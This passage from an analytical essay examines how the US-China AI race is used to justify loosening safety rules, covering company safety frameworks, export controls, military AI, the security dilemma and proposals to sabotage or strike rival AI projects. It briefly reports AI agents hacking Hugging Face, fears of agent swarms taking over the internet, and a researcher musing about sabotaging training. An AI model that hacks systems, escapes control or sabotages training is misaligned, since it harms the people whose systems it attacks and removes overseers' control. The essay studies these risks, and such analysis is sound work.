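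Some rules do slow a country down, as Abiri acknowledges. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and many small banks stopped offering mortgages or credit lines. In the most relevant case, Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while they completed a compulsory security assessment. If the American lead is three to six months, a similar delay to American models could erase it. The Chinese regulators soon got faster, and most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks.

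The Chinese case also counts against a common form of the American argument. In January 2025 Sacks wrote that President Biden's AI order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" By then, China had had binding rules for generative AI for a year and a half. The Chinese government was willing to accept the delays those rules caused, even if, as Sacks could answer, they mostly control chatbots' political content.

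Abiri is most convincing on the last condition, that being first must improve security more than haste harms it. When capabilities spread quickly, a country that skips safeguards to get a dangerous model first may be giving the same capability to everyone else a few months later. Criminals and foreign agents can also use the country's own models if the safeguards are weak. Abiri says deregulation would remove the screening of synthetic DNA orders and tests of whether a model can help make weapons, among other things, and it is difficult to see how dropping either would make Americans safer from China.

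Not every AI rule improves security. A law on automated hiring may be good, but it doesn't stop anyone from making a virus, so dropping it for the sake of speed would not reduce protection against attack. "Regulation" covers too many things for either side to win the argument in general. Officials who cite security would have to say which rule they want to remove, how much time that would save, and what the rule had been preventing.

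### When the rival is a reason for control

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out compulsory licensing, his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic disabled both models.

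According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the company said the government was concerned about reported ways of "jailbreaking" the models, or getting round their safeguards against misuse. Officials worried more broadly that military intelligence services in China or Russia could misuse advanced models, Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported, citing Reuters. China was thus a reason to withdraw two models in June, after being a reason in May not to review models for 90 days before release.

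This fits securitization theory more closely than anything Trump or Johnson said in September. The government named an enemy, took an exceptional measure and skipped the usual deliberation. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The letter wasn't public, so outsiders could not judge how bad the jailbreaks were.

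The controls lasted until the end of June. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The danger may have been real, and the company may have fixed it in that time. But customers lost access to Anthropic's best models for more than two weeks, while the voluntary framework might have let officials find the same weakness before anyone depended on the models. That framework did not exist yet, because the order had given agencies 60 days to design it. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein, who had an AI-based cyberattack in mind, warned that without an orderly process the government would respond to a dangerous model with whatever it could put together in a hurry, and its response to Fable fits that description.

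The administration also used the US lead in AI as an argument for talking to China. At the Beijing summit in May, American and Chinese delegations discussed a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to talk (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

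He may be right, but the United States has been ahead for as long as the two countries have discussed AI, so there is no period without a US lead to compare. One comparison from the Cold War suggests the opposite, because Moscow agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after it had overtaken the United States in launchers. A country that is behind may want talks to slow down its rival, but it may also refuse any limit that would keep it behind.

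Progress since May has been modest. In early October Washington was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system for AI (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In November Bessent described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents, but neither side committed to slowing down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, though it doesn't make either country's models safer. It also doesn't slow either side down, which is probably why officials who reject a slowdown can support it.

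### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest, though they talk less about a rival's victory than about dependence on foreigners. Officials often call this dependence a "stranglehold" problem. In April 2025, according to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, and urged officials to master "high-end microchips and foundational software". At the United Nations in 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development.

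Abiri takes statements like these to mean that the party treats AI as "a zero-sum contest for national survival". The words he quotes are milder. Xi spoke of high ground and core technologies, and also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI.

The party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which the Central Committee adopted in October 2025, use clearer language of emergency. They call for "extraordinary measures" (*chaochanggui cuoshi*) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in core technologies, naming integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on that list but appears elsewhere in the document, mainly as something to spread through the economy. The extraordinary measures are therefore for chips and software that AI needs and that foreign governments can withhold, and the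 passage is not evidence of a crash programme to build AGI. "Extraordinary" here also refers more to exceptional funding and coordination than to suspending normal rules, which bind the leadership much less in a one-party state.

In a 2021 article, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng applied securitization theory to Chinese AI policy and argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, scholars and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness, the party's concern for its own rule and the rivalry with the United States make these audiences receptive. Zeng also warned that the approach could undermine China's own goals for AI. This is plausible, since a company that Beijing praises for its part in a national struggle will find it harder to win foreign customers and partners.

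Zeng's account suggests a difference from the United States, where Trump has to persuade senators who can vote 99 to 1 against him. A Chinese mayor who hears that AI is vital to national security can hardly vote against it, but he can label a project he already wanted "AI". Public agreement is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese audience has accepted the claim, and researchers learn more from spending. Zeng wrote before ChatGPT and before the American chip controls of 2022, which gave the Chinese government a much better example of a threat from abroad.

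Competition has also led the Chinese government to give up some control over AI companies for the sake of speed, but not its control over political speech. When regulators finished their rules for generative AI in July 2023, they dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its demand that all output be accurate. They kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

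When American officials cite China, Chinese officials and state media respond by citing the Americans. After the statements of September 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Xin Qiang, a scholar at Fudan University who thinks containing China is crowding out safety in American policy. Zhou Mi, of a Chinese trade research academy, said Americans always assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

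Zhou is accusing Americans of mirror-imaging, or assuming that their rivals think as they do, and Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" does little to refute him. But Ma Jihua, another of the *Global Times* experts, was also guessing at what rivals want when he said that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants only its rivals to do so. He offered no more evidence for his claim than Trump did.

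## How the argument loosens safety rules in companies and armed forces

The argument that a rival won't wait has an effect only when someone rewrites a rule, and the companies that build frontier AI set many of the rules for it. Each leading developer publishes a *safety framework*, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

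When companies loosen a safety rule because "the rival won't wait", they usually argue from *marginal risk*, the danger that one company's model adds to the danger from everyone else's. Suppose a company refuses to release any model that could help an amateur make a virus unless the model has a strong filter. A competitor then releases an equally capable model with no filter. Anyone who wants to make a virus can now use the competitor's model, so the company's restraint protects few people and loses it customers.

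That argument is fair for misuse, because a criminal needs only one model, but much weaker for loss of control, because each powerful model adds another chance for something to go wrong. If two companies each run an independent 5% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost twice one company's risk. A competitor's recklessness is therefore a poor reason for a company to be reckless, unless its own model could stop the competitor's.

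### What the frameworks allow

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, leaves the Preparedness Framework in place for the most serious risks.

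The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company reasons that these safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, so whether it adopts them itself may depend on what the others do.

Anthropic went further when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose July version was still current in early December, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following alone. The company promises to delay a dangerous model in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that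 every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

| Company | When competitors affect the rule | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | That it is adjusting its requirements |
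| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Not specified for this case | Not specified for this case |
| Anthropic | It promises to delay only if it clearly leads or all relevant competitors are careful | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, plus the board and an independent trust if marginal risk plays a major role | How competitors compare, how this affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation |

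OpenAI's requirements stay as they are when it can't tell how careful a competitor is, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply in that case, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information. The promise also doesn't apply in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is what people usually mean when they say a rival won't wait. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the people under the most pressure to carry on.

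Both promises to delay also apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI systems doing AI research seem to have doubled the pace of progress.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This promise is useful because a company that relies on marginal risk can otherwise make its product sound safe when it means only that other products are just as dangerous. But an outside review of the report is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a highly capable model is involved and the public version leaves out important information.

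Anthropic says it made the change because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if careful developers stopped alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic also concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do.

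Changing a bad promise early has some advantages over breaking it in a crisis. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the view that Anthropic was right to drop the pledge but that people should still hold a company accountable for breaking its word. Dropping the pledge harms more than Anthropic's reputation, because a promise to pause is useful to competitors only if they believe it, and they now have less reason to believe the next one.

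### How standards ratchet down

Suppose three companies test their models for 12, 10 and 6 weeks before release. The two more careful companies each have a clause that lets them reduce testing to slightly more than the least careful company does. They both cut their tests to seven weeks, and the average falls from more than nine weeks to less than seven, even though no company tests for less than the original minimum of six weeks.

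Testing times can shrink further if the companies misjudge one another. The third company hears that the others have cut their tests, wrongly guesses that they now take five weeks, and goes down to four. The others see this and drop to five. Each can truthfully say that it was responding to the competition. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first helps prevent this, provided OpenAI can find out what happens inside another company.

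Individuals reason the same way. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, expects AI to write his specialised code as well as he does within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he wrote in September 2026 that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models "would develop all the same" and end his career anyway. He also wants to keep the American company Anthropic from controlling the best AI, much as American companies cite China as the reason they can't stop.

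Standards can also rise through imitation, as they did when other companies copied Anthropic's framework. Anthropic still promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor that finds a much better safeguard at similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a model for this. A company that wants to copy a safeguard has to build it, while a company that wants to drop one can do so in an afternoon, so I'd expect—

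other things being equal—standards to fall faster than they rise.

Competition's effect on actual safety work is harder to establish than its effect on the written rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is the obvious explanation, but OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, and shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse.

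There is also evidence in the other direction. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is a much smaller step than pausing development, but Anthropic took it without waiting for its competitors.

### Slowing down by no more than the lead

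Dario Amodei announced that pause in the second of his two essays on "pacing the frontier". The essays are the most explicit attempt so far to work out how much caution a rivalry allows. In the September essay, he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

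But Amodei also argued, in Bauschard's summary, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks the projects would then either take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid or be able to dominate democracies militarily.

The rule requires a good estimate of the lead. Suppose American companies believe that they are eight months ahead and therefore reach the next dangerous level of capability eight months later than they could have. The result depends on how large the lead really was, and on whether the slowdown also holds the rival back:

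| Real lead | If the rival keeps its pace | If the rival slows by four months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months behind | level |
| 8 months | level | 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | 4 months ahead | 8 months ahead |

If the lead was four months and the rival keeps its pace, the companies have caused the outcome they feared. If it was 12, they rushed unnecessarily and could have spent another four months on safety. Even if their estimate was exactly right, they have no lead left. They could plan for a four-month lead to be safe, but they would give up eight months of safety work if the real lead was 12. Which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous it is to fall behind and how dangerous it is to hurry, neither of which can be worked out from the size of the lead.

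The companies could slow down one month at a time and measure the lead again each month. This would catch many errors in the estimate, but not those caused by a model the rival keeps secret.

The right-hand column allows for Hyams's point that Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too. *America First* also finds this plausible but speculative. If Hyams is right, the United States can slow down for longer than Amodei's rule suggests.

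A larger problem is that the lead may be shorter than the time the work needs. Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, but Treasury Secretary Bessent put the lead at three to six months in April. To close the gap, Amodei wants the two governments to coordinate. He also repeated Anthropic's call for tighter chip controls, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In Amodei's plan, restrictions on China are partly meant to give US developers time to be cautious.

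Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the gap is far too wide for this. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years and so probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If Beijing were determined to race anyway, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which is close to Amodei's rule, so the two disagree mostly about what to try first.

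Bauschard mainly objects that "lead" has no single meaning. Being ahead on a benchmark is different from having a cyberweapon that the other side can't detect or recover from, and the advantage might disappear with the next release. A government learns little from a lead measured in months unless someone also explains what a rival could do with those months. He also sees a contradiction, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient instrument of the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes first mentions the risk that Chinese projects lose control of their AI, then discusses military domination.

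Karpf is more concerned with who would enforce the slowdown. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, much like the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who lack that backing, and earn a fraction of what the staff around them do, would either be outmatched or end up applying for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed.

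Amodei has answered part of this criticism. His September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and in the sequel he made them one of five principles for legislation, so he appears to want more than industry self-regulation. But a law alone would not fix the problem of pay, and until Congress passes one, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

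The sequel rejects a pause, but Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Few people who appeal to necessity say what would make them stop, though Anthropic itself would decide whether its condition had been met.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that good intentions make much difference to a race. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) discusses Scott Alexander's fallback plan, in which careful companies get ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. He argues that this is functionally the same as the cruder plan of beating the bad guys, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate. The plans do differ at the end if the careful company stops to do the safety work, but until then a rival can't tell them apart. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing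 to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### Armed forces

Military engineers have long-established rules about acceptable risk, some of which date from a real arms race. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 study from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers are using a supposed race with China to set those rules aside. They contrast the developers with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr supported the use of the atomic bomb on Japan, but he still wanted society to decide how much risk it would accept and engineers to design to that limit. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target far below it.

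Starr thought that an engineer's job in a democracy ends with measuring risk. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers now both measure risk and decide how much is acceptable. They expect this to backfire, because unreliable models in weapons and infrastructure would give an adversary new weaknesses to exploit. A country that lowered its standards to stay ahead of China would then be less secure against it, which is the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in their subtitle.

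Their history is better at showing that another approach is possible than at showing how far standards have fallen. They say nobody has agreed on a risk threshold for AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare with today's. Starr's limit was also for civilian power stations, while the American armed forces ran much larger risks with nuclear weapons and accidentally dropped several in the 1950s and 1960s.

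The Pentagon has since put the argument into an official instruction. In an AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race that the faster side wins, and tells his department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. This turns the fifth premise of an appeal to necessity into a general rule. The rule may well be right for software that schedules repairs, where a mistake wastes a few hours, but an error in software that helps choose targets could kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. Starr would have asked how imperfect the alignment could be before moving slowly became the less risky choice, and the rule sets no such limit.

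Hegseth also wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use, which led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

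The government made the designation under two different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each version. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

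Competition with China does not explain the whole dispute. The Pentagon could object to a supplier's limits even if it had no rival, because it believes that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use weapons. The memorandum makes it likely that the wish for speed contributed, but the court's reasoning was based on control, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A commander has good reason to worry that a supplier could change or disable a system during a war, but developers also need to be able to change a model to repair it when it turns out to be dangerous.

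## How the argument drives escalation between rivals

In a January 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly on AI was riskier than imperfect alignment. Chinese officers can read the memorandum too, and they have to guess whether the United States is defending itself or wants to dominate them. If they guess that it wants to dominate them, they will speed up their own AI work, and American officials will then cite that as a reason to go faster.

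### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, a situation in which one side's defensive steps make the other less secure and prompt it to respond in kind. The standard account is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but governments have few defensive measures that harmless. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw it as a threat. Jervis thinks they were right that it was meant for use against them, but that they overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

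*The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds holes in American software so that engineers can fix them will find holes in Chinese software just as well. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To verify a limit on one, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

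Jervis argues that the fear of holding back while the other side doesn't is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A country that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. Around 1950, opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had that margin of safety, even if the Soviets got the weapon first. Supporters replied that in that case "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The United States got the weapon first, so neither view was tested. People who say that coming second in AI would mean the end of a country are telling its leaders that they have no such margin, and leaders who believe them can't risk waiting to see what a rival does.

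They may also stop looking for other options. A 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Afghan border compared three outcomes, in which Britain built one, Russia built one, or both did, and recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the cheapest outcome, in which neither side built.

### Spirals and failures of deterrence

If both sides want only to be safe, firmness can start a *spiral*, in which each frightens the other into arming further. But if one side wants to expand, it may take the other's restraint as an opening, and deterrence fails. The two cases call for opposite policies:

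| | The rival is mainly afraid | The rival wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and threaten | It arms in response, and both are less safe | It holds back |
| Show restraint | It can relax | It takes what it can |

The British governments of the 1930s believed that fear and misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, so they wrongly treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for a satisfied Germany but "helped destroy Europe". He thinks the French may have made the opposite mistake with a much weaker Germany in the 1920s.

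A government that is sure of its own good intentions finds it especially hard to notice a spiral. When senators asked Dean Acheson in 1949 about the treaty that created NATO, he said it was aimed only at armed aggression. He added that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". It may well be true that the treaty was defensive and that the Soviet Union needed deterring, but Acheson's reasoning treated a Soviet objection as proof of guilt, although a frightened country would have objected too.

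A rival's conduct usually doesn't reveal its motive either. Jervis (2001) argues in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from fear or from ambition, and that scholars need the archives to tell which. He also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but can't have it at the same time, for example because each feels safe only with the larger army. If Washington and Beijing each feel safe only when they are ahead in AI, reassurance can't satisfy both, even if neither means to attack.

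### Why the side that is behind might act early

War destroys so much that two governments should nearly always be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) gives two reasons why they sometimes don't. The first is that each side has secret information about its strength and a reason to bluff. The second is the *commitment problem*, which arises when a government can't bind itself to keep a promise.

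Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Country A would win a war today with a probability of 60%, and war would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both would prefer a deal that gives A between 50 and 70. Now suppose that B's new AI will cut A's chance of winning to 20% next year. War will then be worth only 10 to A and 70 to B, so A can expect at most 30 from a deal. B might promise today to leave A with 55 for good, which would be better for both than fighting now. But nothing will stop B from demanding a new deal next year, so A has a reason to attack now, when war is worth 50 to it, rather than wait and get at most 30.

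A permanent lead in AI would be an extreme case of a commitment problem, because the loser could never recover enough strength to enforce any promise. The Cairo Review quotes one proposal for democracies to isolate their adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The offer may be sincere, but Chinese leaders would have to trust it after losing the power to refuse a worse one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

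Nuclear weapons weaken the case for attacking early because they make war far more destructive. If each side loses 70 in a war instead of 10, A gets 60 − 70 = −10 by attacking now, which is worse than letting B take the whole prize. In his essay for Kreps and Brundage's collection, Fearon doubts that AI would remove this restraint. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at the first attempt, without a realistic test, while the defender used decoys and moved its weapons around. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI can still prevent an invasion and has much less reason to attack early.

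But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Repeating that the loser of the AI race is finished therefore raises the risk of a preventive attack, because the side that is behind may come to believe it.

### Chip controls and China's answers

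Export controls on chips are the mildest measure Washington has taken against Chinese AI, but they have grown steadily since October 2022. According to The Cairo Review, the Biden administration spent two years adding technologies to the controls, changing the performance limits for chips and blacklisting many more Chinese companies. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the earlier rules, but the Trump administration banned its export in April 2025. Later that year, however, the administration began to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

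By May 2025 China had retaliated with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, which carmakers and many other manufacturers need. The rare-earth restrictions came during a tariff war, so the chip controls were only part of the reason for them.

Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* compares the exchange to a snowball and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. Both are forecasts, and Beijing would have strong reasons to hold back, including the danger of war with the United States. But any assessment of the controls should include this risk. Rhodium Group's estimate that strict controls would leave the United States with a larger lead in computing power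 doesn't account for how China might respond.

### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists would rather threaten a rival's AI project directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China could watch the site by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed. Yet Schmidt and Wang had both cited China earlier when they urged the government to spend more on AI.

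Hendrycks and his co-authors propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten everyone else's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so any state that tried to gain dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. Any state that is behind can make this appeal to necessity, and the proposal is meant to ensure that all the major powers know the others will act on it.

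Their ladder of measures starts with spying on developers and goes on to secret interference, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. Above that come open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. They consider physical attacks likely to be unnecessary. They also argue that MAIM "already describes" the present situation, but that it will stay stable only under certain conditions:

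- Each side knows how the other would respond to a threatening project, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a war.
- Each side can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services, through spying or, preferably, inspections.
- Neither side tries to make its data centres invulnerable, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.
- Companies build large data centres far from cities.
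- Chips stay out of the hands of reckless governments and terrorists.

RAND published a critical response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, restates their main objections. One is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Another is that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too poor to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

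The first objection is strongest against physical attacks, while Hendrycks and his colleagues rely mainly on hacking. But hackers may only delay a project, because a developer who loses a training run can usually go back to a saved copy. A state would have to keep repeating its sabotage against engineers who had learned from the last attempt.

The second objection is harder to answer. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and that a spy agency recognises 90% of those but raises a false alarm about 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly identify 45 and wrongly accuse 95. If every accused project were attacked, about two thirds of the attacks would hit projects that threatened nobody. Inspections could reduce that share, but a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide the location of its best computers from rivals.

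The lack of a threshold also makes MAIM less stable than the nuclear deterrence it is modeled on. A leader who isn't sure whether a nuclear attack is coming can wait, because his submarines can retaliate afterwards. If he isn't sure whether a rival is about to reach superintelligence, he has a reason to attack, because he may lose his only chance to stop it by waiting. The threat of attack may not deter the rival, who could hope to finish before anyone strikes.

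Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that states will think of sabotage with or without written rules, so it is better to have them. That is fair, and several of their conditions would be useful even if the deterrent failed. For example, placing data centres far from cities would save lives in any war. It is much less clear that governments should rely on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

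### Attacks on data centres

A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The two countries have lived with each other's nuclear weapons for the six decades since, so a danger that looks intolerable beforehand can turn out to be manageable.

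In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the idea into the debate about AI. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington could keep China from getting AGI. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, it discusses military strikes on data centres as one option, but calls them the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war.

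The report's own findings undermine the case for strikes, although planners can reasonably study a bad option, if only to learn how bad it is. According to the report, AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and building it would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. An American president who accepted both findings would have little reason to risk nuclear war by striking a Chinese data centre.

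In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume rapid progress towards AGI and work through three scenarios for how it might lead to war. They judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, and find that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

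The second finding contradicts the simple version of the commitment problem, in which the side that is behind attacks first. One likely reason is that a state without AGI would have to start a war over a technology that might never work, or might matter less than expected. A state that already had AGI would know its value and might hope to use it to win. If so, the United States, which leads, should worry about its own temptation to attack first as well as China's.

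Whether the AI race makes war more likely depends largely on what leaders expect from the technology. In its account of a later version of the RAND paper, the newsletter Import AI answers the question with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This creates a problem for anyone who thinks AGI is close. Leaders need to hear about it to prepare, but the more convinced they are that the first state to get it will dominate, the more attractive an attack becomes.

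Within days of an online event at which Stokes discussed his report, the Chinese news site China.com (中华网) published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). The headline means "'Utterly reckless': US think tank proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres". The word "reckless" came from an American critic of the idea, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight. The article concedes that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but concludes that such talk is evidence of a dangerous attempt by some American politicians and experts to militarise technology.

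"Proposes" is too strong for a report that recommends an exercise and diplomatic channels with China in the same list. The American press simplified it too, as in Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). Still, a Chinese planner who read the whole report would find that a former American official had discussed bombing China's data centres before the country had AGI. He might sensibly advise burying or hiding some of them. An American analyst who noticed that data centres were missing could then suspect a secret AGI project, much as the US Air Force once took the absence of visible Soviet missile sites as a sign that they were hidden. One news article doesn't show that Beijing has changed its plans, but this sequence could happen without either official being foolish or aggressive.

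### When strength steadies a rivalry

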